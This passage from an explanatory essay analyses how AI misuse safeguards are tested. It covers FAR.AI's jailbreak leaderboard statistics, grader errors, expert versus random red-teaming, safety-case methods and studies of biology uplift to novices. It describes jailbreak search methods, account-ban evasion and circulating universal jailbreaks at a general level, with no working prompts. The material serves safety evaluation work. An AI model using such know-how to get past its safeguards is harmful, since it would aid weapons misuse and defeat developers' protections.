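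For 1,000 draws, the bound is 0.3%. But 0.3% of 100 million variants is 300,000, so a model with that many working jailbreaks could still have produced FAR.AI's clean result, though this would be unlikely. If 100,000 variants worked, or one in every thousand, the chance that 1,000 draws would find none is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%.

The 95% means that if the true share were above 0.3%, at least 95% of such tests would find a weakness. It does not mean that the share has a 95% probability of being below 0.3%, because that probability also depends on how likely a weakness was before anyone tested. The bound applies only to combinations of these 67 blocks, as judged by this grader, against the safeguards each company was running that week.

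The $14,200 figure comes from the same rule. For the models that the team jailbroke, the cost in the table above is the team's spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An appendix adds a more detailed estimate for an attacker who tests each variant on 8 requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and confirms the survivors on 103. The expected cost is the price of a query, times the queries spent on each variant, times the number of variants the attacker must try, with a correction for near-duplicates. The number of variants to try is the number tested divided by the number that worked. When none worked, this would be infinite, so Timm and colleagues divide by 3 instead of zero.

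The resulting floor depends on both the model and how hard the team searched. Ten times as many failed variants would have raised it about tenfold without any change to the safeguards. In biology, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 have exactly the same floor, although the formula is supposed to use each model's own prices.

The floor also looks too high for the thrifty attacker it describes. Screening cut the estimated cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in chemistry from $719 to $102, but the appendix gives $14,200 for the unbroken models with or without screening. If nearly every variant fails the screen, the formula implies about 8 queries per variant instead of 103, which would put the floor closer to $1,100. A particular attacker could also succeed for less than the floor. If 0.3% of variants worked, about one attacker in four would find one within the first 100 tries.

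Even for the broken models, the dollar figures vary with the method. The launch post puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity at $24, and the appendix puts it at $206. The ranking of the models is much more reliable. It stayed the same under every setting the team tried, and the raw counts alone would support it.

### Skilled attackers

The rule of three assumes that the attacker picks variants at random. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random variants were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert red-teamer's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The red-teamer used the same building blocks and did better mostly by leaving out the ones that seldom help.

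Experience therefore multiplied the hit rate by about 12 on one model and 26 on the other. If it did the same on a model where one random variant in a thousand works, an expert would need between 40 and 80 tries on average, compared with 1,000 for a blind search. A developer can therefore infer very little about an expert's chances of success from a bound of 0.3% on random variants.

This reasoning also supports the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that held, because the expert failed in 500 tries at each. At a hit rate of 1.2%, 500 independent tries would almost certainly have included a success. The expert's failure is probably better evidence for these safeguards than the thousand random failures are. However, no formula can turn it into a bound on the success rate of skilled attackers in general, because the 500 variants were one person's choices, not a sample of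 what skilled people would try. The expert also had to spread the variants evenly over 23 basic strategies and, unlike a real attacker, did not tailor them to any model.

Timm and colleagues think that the expert mostly exploited the same weak points more efficiently. Random and expert success rates ranked the ten combinations of model and domain in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean identical order). That is a good reason to use random search, which takes little effort, to find where a weak model is weakest. But all ten combinations come from Grok and Gemini, so the correlation cannot show whether an expert would find something new in a model on which random search finds nothing. The test also left out adaptive attacks, which can do better against the strongest models.

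The UK AI Security Institute's record is a reason to be wary when testers report no successful attacks. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that by December 2025 the institute had broken every system it had tested, though doing so was taking longer. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and over six months the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. These results predate Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which may not follow the pattern, but a developer that claims its model is an exception needs more evidence than 1,500 static attacks.

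Some individual jailbreak attempts still succeed against newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the safety company's tests, uses jailbreaks that the company collects through open competitions. In its November 2026 results, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% on Gemini 4 Neon. Many of the jailbreaks that succeeded may not work on other requests, so a model could score 2.9% here and still have no universal jailbreak in FAR.AI's test. But if each attempt were independent, 24 attempts at 2.9% would give about an even chance of at least one success.

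Gray Swan's figures also show that attackers' success varies widely. In one set of results covering 26 models, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke anything, but together they recorded 157,308 breaks. A test that relies on a handful of people could easily include nobody from the successful quarter.

### Successes the grader missed

A test can also appear to find no way through because the grader marks a success as a failure. FAR.AI used a small language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to score each answer on whether it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it passed on all three. To check the scores, five of FAR.AI's red-teamers read 600 answers, and reviewers rechecked every disagreement. The grader had wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real successes, including 20 of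 60 in biology.

If those misses fell evenly on all answers, a biology attack that worked every time would score about 67%, below the bar of 75%, and would clear the bar by luck about 8% of the time. An attack that really worked on 75% of requests would score about 50% and almost never reach the bar.

It is very unlikely that the misses were spread that evenly, because Grok 4.3 still had ten recorded universal jailbreaks in biology. If each perfect attack had an 8% chance of being counted, it would take more than a hundred of them, out of the expert's 500 attacks, to produce ten. More likely, the misses clustered on particular requests or kinds of answer, so the grader judged some attacks almost correctly and others very badly. This makes the count more believable for the attacks it includes, but it also means that an attack whose answers confuse the grader could work every time and never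 be counted.

The figure of one third probably understates the problem. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the team deliberately checked equal numbers of answers that the grader had passed and failed. In biology, that works out at 40 of each. All 40 passes were real successes, but so were 20 of the 40 failures. If the grader passed one biology answer in five in the full test, and half of the rest were again real successes, it would have missed two thirds of the successes. The clean biology results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore deserve little weight.

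The check is more encouraging for the stronger models. The red-teamers read 100 answers from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after the second look they found no real success that the grader had missed. But both models are older than those on the leaderboard, and the totals for each domain imply that none of the 200 answers concerned biology.

Errors in the other direction are also possible. The people checking the grader were specialists in jailbreaks, not in chemistry or biology, and nobody tested whether the harmful answers were correct. Some of the universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 may have produced confident but wrong answers. Timm and colleagues reply that, according to recent research, jailbreaks stop degrading answers as models become more capable, so a developer cannot rely on wrong answers for safety.

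### A minimum standard and the weakest model

FAR.AI draws firm conclusions only from bad results. Along with the leaderboard, it published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques can reliably get usable help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. Other companies have publicly described the defences needed and already use them. A model that fails is therefore open to attacks that its developer could have stopped with existing methods, while one that passes has resisted common static attacks but may still be vulnerable to others.

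This asymmetry is sound, since one repeatable success proves that a weakness exists, while testers could fail many times and still have missed one. But the standard's requirements reflect what the better companies already do, and they are the same for a model with modest biological skills as for one that could replace a rare expert. Developers could also pass by training their safeguards on the listed techniques, without making them much harder to break by other means. FAR.AI plans to update the standard as attackers and defenders develop new tools and as more capable models bring new risks.

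Unlike a company's own tests, the leaderboard can also show whether an attacker whom one model refuses could get help from another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that such an attacker will probably try several models, so everyone's security depends heavily on the capable models with the weakest safeguards within reach. Even if Anthropic is right that Fable 5 held, the attacker may still get help from Grok 4.5.

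How much this reduces the value of Fable 5's safeguards depends on how much more capable Fable 5 is. If Grok 4.5 is just as useful for making a chemical weapon, a refusal from Fable 5 delays the attacker by about an hour. If only Fable 5 has the necessary capability, its safeguards block help that the attacker cannot get elsewhere. FAR.AI's results don't show which is true, because the team did not measure how useful the answers were. Switching companies still carries some risk for the attacker, because each failed attempt gives somebody another chance to notice.

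### The limits of testing in reliability engineering

Engineers who certify aircraft software faced the same statistical problem decades ago. A flight-critical component should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing alone would take three billion such flights without a failure, or about 3.4 million years of flying. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that statistical methods could not establish reliability at this level. It also found that models that extrapolate from the decline in failures as engineers fix faults needed far too much testing.

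*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* recounts that Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. Even the international standard IEC 61508, which recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, acknowledges that very high reliability is extremely hard to demonstrate through such testing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim on scientific grounds "relatively modest".

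For jailbreaks, the sums are smaller but just as discouraging. FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on its random search of Grok 4.5. To lower the bound from three in a thousand to one in a million, it would have to test three million variants without finding one that worked, which would cost about $11 million at the same price per variant. Even then, 100 million variants could include up to 100 working jailbreaks. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm one of them could do.

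Engineers who test aircraft software also have an advantage over safeguard testers, because they can imitate the mix of conditions that flights produce. Attackers deliberately search for the rare inputs that make a safeguard fail, so a low failure rate on typical inputs offers much less protection against them.

Layering safeguards could reduce the amount of testing needed, but this depends on the safeguards failing independently. If three safeguards do so and each misses one attack in a hundred, only one attack in a million gets past all three, and a developer could establish this by testing each safeguard a few hundred times. Butler and Finelli studied the same approach in software, where separate teams write versions of a program in the hope that they will not all fail together. They found that experiments could not justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. The assumption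 is also doubtful for safeguards. In the worst case, all three miss the same attacks, and one in a hundred still gets through.

### Other grounds for confidence

A clean result means more when the same method has found weaknesses elsewhere. Laboratory scientists check that a test works by including a positive control, a sample that should test positive. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are positive controls for FAR.AI's toolkit, which clearly can break a poorly guarded model. In biology the only positive control is Grok 4.3, with ten universal jailbreaks, so a clean result there is weaker evidence than one in chemistry or cybersecurity.

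Testing each layer separately can also reveal problems that a test of the whole system misses. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example from that autumn. Versions of the model with full production safeguards refused every request in a benchmark on evading screening. An early version with the outer biology classifiers switched off rarely refused, so the classifiers had apparently been responsible for nearly all the refusals. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off.

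The two models that FAR.AI did not break may differ in a similar way. Claude Fable 5's system blocked every plain request before the model wrote anything. GPT-5.6 Sol's system blocked only about 1% of the chemical requests at that point and left the model to refuse the others. Both models scored zero, but a fault in the filter would let many more extra requests reach Fable 5 than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the results don't show how well Fable 5 would refuse them.

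Aviation engineers rely on design as well as tests. Johnson and Butler explain in *Design for Validation* that mathematical proof is practical only for systems built to allow it, with few interacting components and simple patterns of failure. Large language models are not built that way, but the rules around them can be simple, and some of those rules limit the damage even when the classifiers are weak. Suppose that 0.3% of random variants work and that the company closes an account after 20 attempts. An attacker with one account then has about a 6% chance of succeeding. With ten accounts, the chance is 45%. The protection therefore depends mostly on how well the company can tell that the accounts belong to one person, and the company can investigate that ability directly.

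Clean test results also go out of date as safeguards change. FAR.AI tested Fable 5's biology safeguards in July, and Constantin reported that Anthropic loosened them in August. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) now tracks such changes by regularly repeating the same prompts. Between early October and early November, most models' results barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%.

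Developers sometimes cite the lack of a published jailbreak for a released model, but this is weak evidence that its safeguards work. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe researchers who cannot publish their findings because they have signed non-disclosure agreements, and others who stay quiet because looking for harmful outputs breaks the developers' terms of use. Gleave has an interest in the matter because he runs FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for developers and ranks released ones. He therefore also knows first-hand how much testers have to leave out of what they publish.

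## How can test results be turned into an estimate of risk?

Safeguard tests measure how much time and money an attack takes and how often attacks succeed. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm the release is likely to add. If the quickest tester took 30 hours to beat a classifier, the developer still doesn't know how many attackers would have given up by then, or how likely the rest would be to cause harm with the model's help. Estimating harm from test results therefore requires several further claims, some of them about people nobody has tested. A safety case lays out these claims so that others can check them.

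Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard. Under that definition, a safety case is an argument that a system is safe only for a given use in a given environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and others have since adopted them.

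A safety case divides one broad claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example from cybersecurity, in which a developer claims that it could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. The developer allows one day for monitoring to detect the attack, five for staff to revise the safety case and one for the shutdown. It offers a successful rehearsal as evidence for the shutdown step. It also has to claim that no time passes between the steps, because any delay would push the total past seven days, and that the rehearsal resembled a real emergency, because otherwise it would not be good evidence.

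Stating the conditions makes it clear when the main claim is no longer supported. Safety engineers call a reason for doubt a defeater. It may contradict a claim, discredit the evidence, or break the link between them. In the example, signs that staff would ignore the shutdown procedure under pressure would defeat the rehearsal as evidence. In Barrett and colleagues' method, the claim that the rehearsal supports and every claim above it then count as unsupported until the developer refutes the defeater or openly accepts it as a remaining doubt. A safety case for a model with safeguards can lose its support in the same way when someone steals the parameters, the company loosens a classifier, or someone finds a jailbreak that the argument had ruled out.

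Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. Safety engineers start building the argument when design begins, and the final tests are only one part of it. AI developers mostly start when the model is finished, and argue that it is safe because nobody found a serious problem. Engineers call a document that merely confirms a decision "paper safety". The criticism is fair for choices that a developer cannot easily revisit before a launch, such as what to leave out of the training data, but it is weaker for classifiers and account bans, which a developer can still change after release.

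### AISI's five principles

In February 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recommended a five-step procedure for evaluating safeguards against misuse. According to its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the developer first writes down its requirements, including which threat actors it has in mind and what it assumes about them. For example, a usage policy that forbids users to carry out cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so, which can be tested.

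The developer then lists its safeguards in a plan. Some stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep threat actors from getting access, and some keep the other safeguards working over time. AISI leaves protection against model theft to other documents.

The third step is to document evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, using methods such as red-teaming of the whole system and its parts, fixed sets of prompts, and automated attacks. AISI wants outsiders either to gather some of this evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered. The fourth step is to plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear. Finally, the developer uses the evidence and the plan to justify in writing that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. AISI recommends giving this justification to third parties to criticise,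 and sees value in publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

The procedure sets no minimum standard, so a developer could follow all five steps and still release a poorly guarded model if it had set itself an easy requirement at the start. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a later post by the AI Security Institute, addresses the missing question of which measurements to use and what values correspond to a given level of risk.

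### A hypothetical developer

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which AISI wrote with outside researchers, describes a hypothetical developer whose tests show that its model, without safeguards, would give a novice meaningful help with causing large-scale harm. The developer therefore cannot argue that the model is safe because it lacks the ability to help. It has to show that the model with safeguards adds less than some amount of expected harm, which the paper calls T. The novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an "attempt" means spending more than two weeks on the project.

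The imaginary developer uses refusal training, classifiers, identity checks and account bans. It pays for reports of jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might spend, and retrains its safeguards daily against any it finds.

To measure how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the project. Red-teamers try to get the model to answer these requests in any order they choose, which makes their task easier than a real attacker's. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). The result for each red-teamer is a curve that relates time spent evading the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

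The developer tests account bans separately, since testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the system notifies testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. If a tester worked for 40 hours and would have lost five accounts that each take eight hours to replace, the developer records 80 hours. Experts then adjust for illegal methods that testers cannot try. The developer combines the testers' curves and extends them beyond the end of the test.

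### From added effort to deterred attempts

Extra effort reduces risk only if it makes some attackers stop before they succeed. Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model to calculate how many stop. Besides the red-team results, its main inputs are the number of attempts a year, the average harm from a success, how long attackers are willing to work, and their chance of success after a given time, both with no AI and with the unguarded model. Experts estimate most of these inputs.

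The red-team results enter through a simple shift in time:

chance of success with the guarded model after (t + E) days = chance with the unguarded model after t days

Here E is the time an attacker needs to get past the safeguards for all the requests they would have made by day t. For example, suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and can use two a day, so the work takes 30 days with the unguarded model. If evading the safeguards for 60 requests takes another 90 days, the attacker reaches the same point on day 120. The developer then estimates what share of attackers would work for 120 days. It adds up the chances of success over all attackers, multiplies the total by the number of attempts and the harm per success, and subtracts the harm it would expect without any AI.

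The published formula for harm without AI contains the success curve for the unguarded model. This must be a mistake, because the definitions beside it specify the curve without AI. Taken literally, the formula would make every guarded model look harmless or even beneficial. The shift in time can also mislead. If evading the safeguards takes long enough, the attacker's estimated chance of success falls below that of someone who never used the model, so the delay is counted as a benefit of the safeguards. Real attackers could give up on the model and carry on without it, so a cautious developer would never let the estimate for the guarded model fall below the estimate for no AI.

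The developer performs this calculation before release and updates it afterwards as red-teamers continue to search for jailbreaks. It releases the model only if the estimate is below the threshold T. After release, if the forecast for one month ahead rises above T, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the month is over.

Clymer and colleagues checked the one-month limit with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly disabled every safeguard. The risk took three months to reach T, because attempts take time, so a developer that responded within one month would have acted soon enough. They call the limit arbitrary and acknowledge it would be far too long for a harm that someone could complete in days. The method also works poorly for cybersecurity when an attacker needs only a few requests, or when there are too many routes to harm for any set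 of test requests to represent.

The finished safety case rests on the claims that the model adds serious risk only through the route the developer studied, that the safeguards and promised responses keep that risk below T, and that the safeguards stay in place. Much of the evidence listed at the bottom of the argument is simply "expert assessment".

### A worked example

A smaller version of the calculation shows how the inputs interact. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that 100 people a year attempt some serious harm. Each has a 1% chance of success without the model and a 2% chance with its full help. Without safeguards, the model raises the expected number of successes from one a year to two. If safeguards leave only 10% of attackers with that help, the model adds:

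100 × (0.02 − 0.01) × 0.10 = 0.1 successes a year

This is an average of one added success every ten years. The 10% could come from the earlier timing example, if every attacker would work for 30 days but only one in ten would work for 120 days. Suppose also that the developer's limit is 0.2 added successes a year, so the model passes. The table below shows the effect of halving and doubling each input while holding the others fixed.

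| Input | Starting value | Added successes if halved | Added successes if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 100 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Chance of success without the model | 1% | 0.15 | 0 |
| Chance of success with full help | 2% | 0 | 0.3 |
| Share of attackers who still get help | 10% | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The estimate depends most on the chance of success with full help. Doubling that chance triples the added risk, because the model's contribution is the difference between two small numbers, the chances of success with and without its help. Even using 2.2% instead of 2% changes the result by a fifth. Safeguard tests inform only the last row of the table, so the chance of success with full help has to come from studies of what people can do with the unguarded model.

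However, the share in the last row is the input most likely to change suddenly. If a universal jailbreak became common knowledge, that share could rise from 10% to nearly 100% within days, and the added risk would rise nearly tenfold. The number of dangerous people and the abilities of a given model change more slowly.

A developer can also work backwards from the risk it will accept. If its limit is 0.2 added successes, it can tolerate at most 20% of attackers getting help, which gives the red team a definite target.

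Clymer and colleagues treat the number of attempts as fixed, but a capable model might encourage people to try who otherwise would not have. If it drew in 20 more, there would be 120 attempts with an average success rate of 1.1%, or 1.32 successes a year instead of one. The model would then add 0.32 and fail. Most of the increase would come from people whom the safeguards had stopped from getting any help.

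### Testers and real attackers

Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers who are more skilled on average than the novices they stand in for. The developer would hire people with a record of beating safeguards, pay them large bonuses, give them at least as much information as attackers would have, and make sure they own no shares in the company. This is sensibly cautious, but an average can hide the few who get through easily. If nine testers never get through and the tenth gets through in a day, the developer should conclude that perhaps a tenth of attackers would face almost no barrier.

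Small teams cannot measure such a share precisely. Suppose ten testers each work as long as the most persistent attackers would, and all of them fail. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, up to 26% of similar people could still succeed, which would put the model in the worked example over its limit. To bring the bound below 20%, the developer would need 14 testers who all failed. If each tester worked for 120 days, that would take more than four years of combined work, so developers run shorter tests and extrapolate, which is least reliable for the most persistent attackers.

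### How many people give up

Even if a developer measures perfectly how much effort an attack takes, it still has to guess how many attackers would put in that much effort. The 10% in the worked example assumes that one attacker in ten would work for 120 days. If the true share is 30%, the model adds 0.3 successes a year and exceeds the limit, even though the red-team results are the same. People who set out to cause mass harm are rare, and those who have already spent more than two weeks on a project may be unusually persistent.

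The guess about how long attackers will keep trying also affects the estimated benefit of improving a safeguard. A better classifier that raised the time to success from 120 days to 150 would make a large difference if many attackers give up in their fifth month, but almost none if those who last four months would continue for a year. Clymer and colleagues rely on surveys of experts to estimate how long attackers will persist. They describe the calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution where a safety case is sensitive to the model's details.

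### Layers that fail together

Layering safeguards, which the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls defence-in-depth, helps less when the same attackers get past every layer. Suppose the 10% in the worked example came from two separate tests, one showing that 20% of attackers can beat the classifiers and another showing that 50% can get around account bans. Multiplying the two gives 10%, but this is correct only if attackers who can beat the classifiers are as likely as other attackers to get around the bans. If all of them can, 20% of attackers get past both safeguards, which doubles the added risk and leaves the model with no margin.

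Some dependence is likely, because patience, money and technical skill help with both tasks. Dependence can also arise inside the company. Barrett and colleagues point out that several claims a safety case treats as separate may rest on the same budget, team and research findings. The best way to check whether layers fail independently is to compare their actual mistakes, as Cunningham and colleagues did with their probe and their larger classifier.

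A developer can measure part of the dependence between classifiers and bans by having the same people attack both. If 10 of 50 testers beat the classifiers, and 9 of those 10 also get around the bans, then 18% beat both layers, and the developer doesn't need to multiply separate success rates. Clymer and colleagues lose this information because they use a separate red team to test bans. Their main test records when each attack would have led to a ban, so it captures the fact that a jailbreak that escapes detection also escapes a ban. But they measure the delay caused by each ban on other people, and the best jailbreakers may be able to replace an account much faster.

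### One jailbreak, many users

Clymer and colleagues also assume that each attempt is independent. This fails when attackers talk to each other, because one can find a jailbreak and the others can reuse it. Suppose that, in the worked example, a working jailbreak circulates for one month of the year and everyone who makes an attempt that month gets full help. The average share who get help over the year rises from 10% to 17.5%, and the added risk rises from 0.1 to 0.175. Three such months would raise the added risk to 0.325, well past the limit.

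The simulation covers the sudden loss of all safeguards, but its three months of warning assume that news of the jailbreak does not inspire more attempts and that the developer notices the jailbreak at once. The developer's month to respond starts only when it identifies the problem. If a jailbreak circulates privately for two months before anyone at the company learns of it, a one-month repair uses up all three months. Bounties and black-market purchases help mainly by shortening this delay, which a developer could include in the simulation instead of assuming there is none.

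### Stating confidence in the argument

Because so many steps are uncertain, a decision-maker will want to know how far to trust the conclusion, as well as how large the risk is. Barrett and colleagues compare this trust to confidence in a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts a sunny day and past predictions of this kind were wrong one time in twenty, a listener can be 95% confident in the prediction. Similarly, a developer might claim that its model adds at most 0.2 successes a year and have 70% confidence in the argument behind that claim. A weaker claim, such as at most 0.5, would deserve more confidence.

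Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate such a figure for the seven-day shutdown. They used Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in which an assessor gives each piece of the argument a probability and combines them upwards. The shutdown argument has seven pieces: the three steps, a condition attached to each, and the condition that no time passes between them. If the pieces are independent and all must hold, the assessor multiplies their probabilities. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, each piece then needs a probability p such that

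p⁷ = 0.95

which gives p = 99.3%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts and does not need independence, gives almost the same answer. With 90% confidence in each piece, the product is only 48%. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues has about ten claims at its lowest level, so even 95% confidence in each would leave about 60% in the whole.

Multiplication also lowers the score whenever an author spells out one more condition, even if this makes the argument clearer. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use. Their replacement takes account of why an argument has several parts. When two lines of evidence support the same claim in different ways, the second should raise confidence. If either would be enough alone and each leaves a 10% doubt, the remaining doubt is 1% when their weaknesses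 are unrelated, but it can be as high as 10% when they share a weakness. An assessor therefore has to judge here too whether the lines of evidence are independent.

Many safety engineers distrust all such numbers. Graydon and Holloway, in NASA's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, knew of little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Advocates of these techniques usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment or a historical study. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

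The main alternative is organised criticism. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the developer try to refute the safety case. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One person involved thought the reviewers found it partly because they were not strongly inclined to confirm that the system was safe. Bloomfield and Rushby also first check an argument's logic and challenge it, then use numbers to compare arguments and find their weakest parts.

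### The charge of false precision

Critics of numbers also worry that a figure such as 0.1 successes a year looks like a measurement when it is mostly opinion. Their best example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that left out much of the uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby counter with a verbal estimate that misled people. During planning for the Bay of Pigs invasion, the failed American-backed landing in Cuba in 1961, people understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and the confusion contributed to the failure.

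A developer that releases a model has judged the added risk acceptable, even if it gives no numbers. That judgment implies some estimate of how many people will attempt misuse, how much the model helps them and how many the safeguards stop. If the developer says only that the risk is "low", nobody can tell whether it means 0.01 successes a year or 0.5, or which of these estimates to challenge. The developer can avoid false precision by publishing each estimate as a range that reflects how uncertain it is.

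In the worked example, suppose the number of attempts, the added chance of success and the share of attackers who get help could each be three times too high or too low. If all three errors were in the same direction, the added risk could be anywhere from 0.004 to 2.7 successes a year. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and a standard calculation using a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives a 90% range of about 0.015 to 0.67. The true figure then has about a 73% chance of being below the limit of 0.2.

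Clymer and colleagues, however, set their limit on expected harm, which is the average over all these possibilities. That average is about 0.195, because the high values lie much further from 0.1 than the low ones. A developer that reported only its central estimate would not know that the model had used nearly all of its allowance, rather than the half it seemed to use.

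## What would misplaced confidence cost if the danger is a biological weapon?

A count of successful attacks doesn't show how much damage each one does. A biological attack could kill a handful of people or start a pandemic, so the harm from a developer trusting its safeguards too much could vary enormously. That harm also depends on how much the model would help someone who got past the safeguards, which researchers have measured in both desk-based tasks and laboratory work.

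### Novices at a computer

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to work out why a laboratory experiment has failed and how to fix it, which people usually learn from experience rather than textbooks. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the test has 322 questions, and three dozen leading experts who took portions of it averaged 22%. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies exactly which ones are true. Someone guessing at random would get a question with four statements right one time in 16, and one with more statements less often.

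The first strong results from AI models came in 2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the leading model scored 43.8%, about twice the virologists' average in their own specialties. METR (2026), a group that measures what AI systems can do, notes that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists. By spring 2026, the newest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists. Even at 61%, a model gets about two in five questions wrong, and a user who needs its help will have trouble telling which answers are wrong.

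*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested what people could do with AI models, which a model's score alone does not show. The study gave eight sets of biology problems to 57 novices. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, while experts scored 31.0%.

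Across all tasks, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's headline figure is that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats this, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with AI. The comparison with experts also needs some care, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

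AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets, a long virology problem on which novices scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave everyone the scientific paper that explained the method. If so, much of the models' value on the other sets may have come from finding the right information. The result is shaky, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

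On most of the tests, the models did better alone than with a novice, so the participants were not getting all they could from the models. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards barely hindered people, because 89.6% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it would include anyone who never met a refusal or who met one and didn't mention it. It also fits a total of 77 people, more than the study had, so it may count some of them more than once.

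### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this advantage would carry over to practical work. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial, the largest of its kind, in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had no safety classifiers, so the trial measured what an attacker might gain after getting past the classifiers.

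For eight weeks, the participants spent four hours each weekday in a fully equipped laboratory. They had five tasks, which together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

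| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters had predicted for the core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |

AI gave no advantage on the main measure, but the trial could easily have missed one because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or raised it to about two and a half times the rate without AI.

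After seeing the main result, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. The trial therefore best supports a modest benefit, and a very large one on the average task is unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

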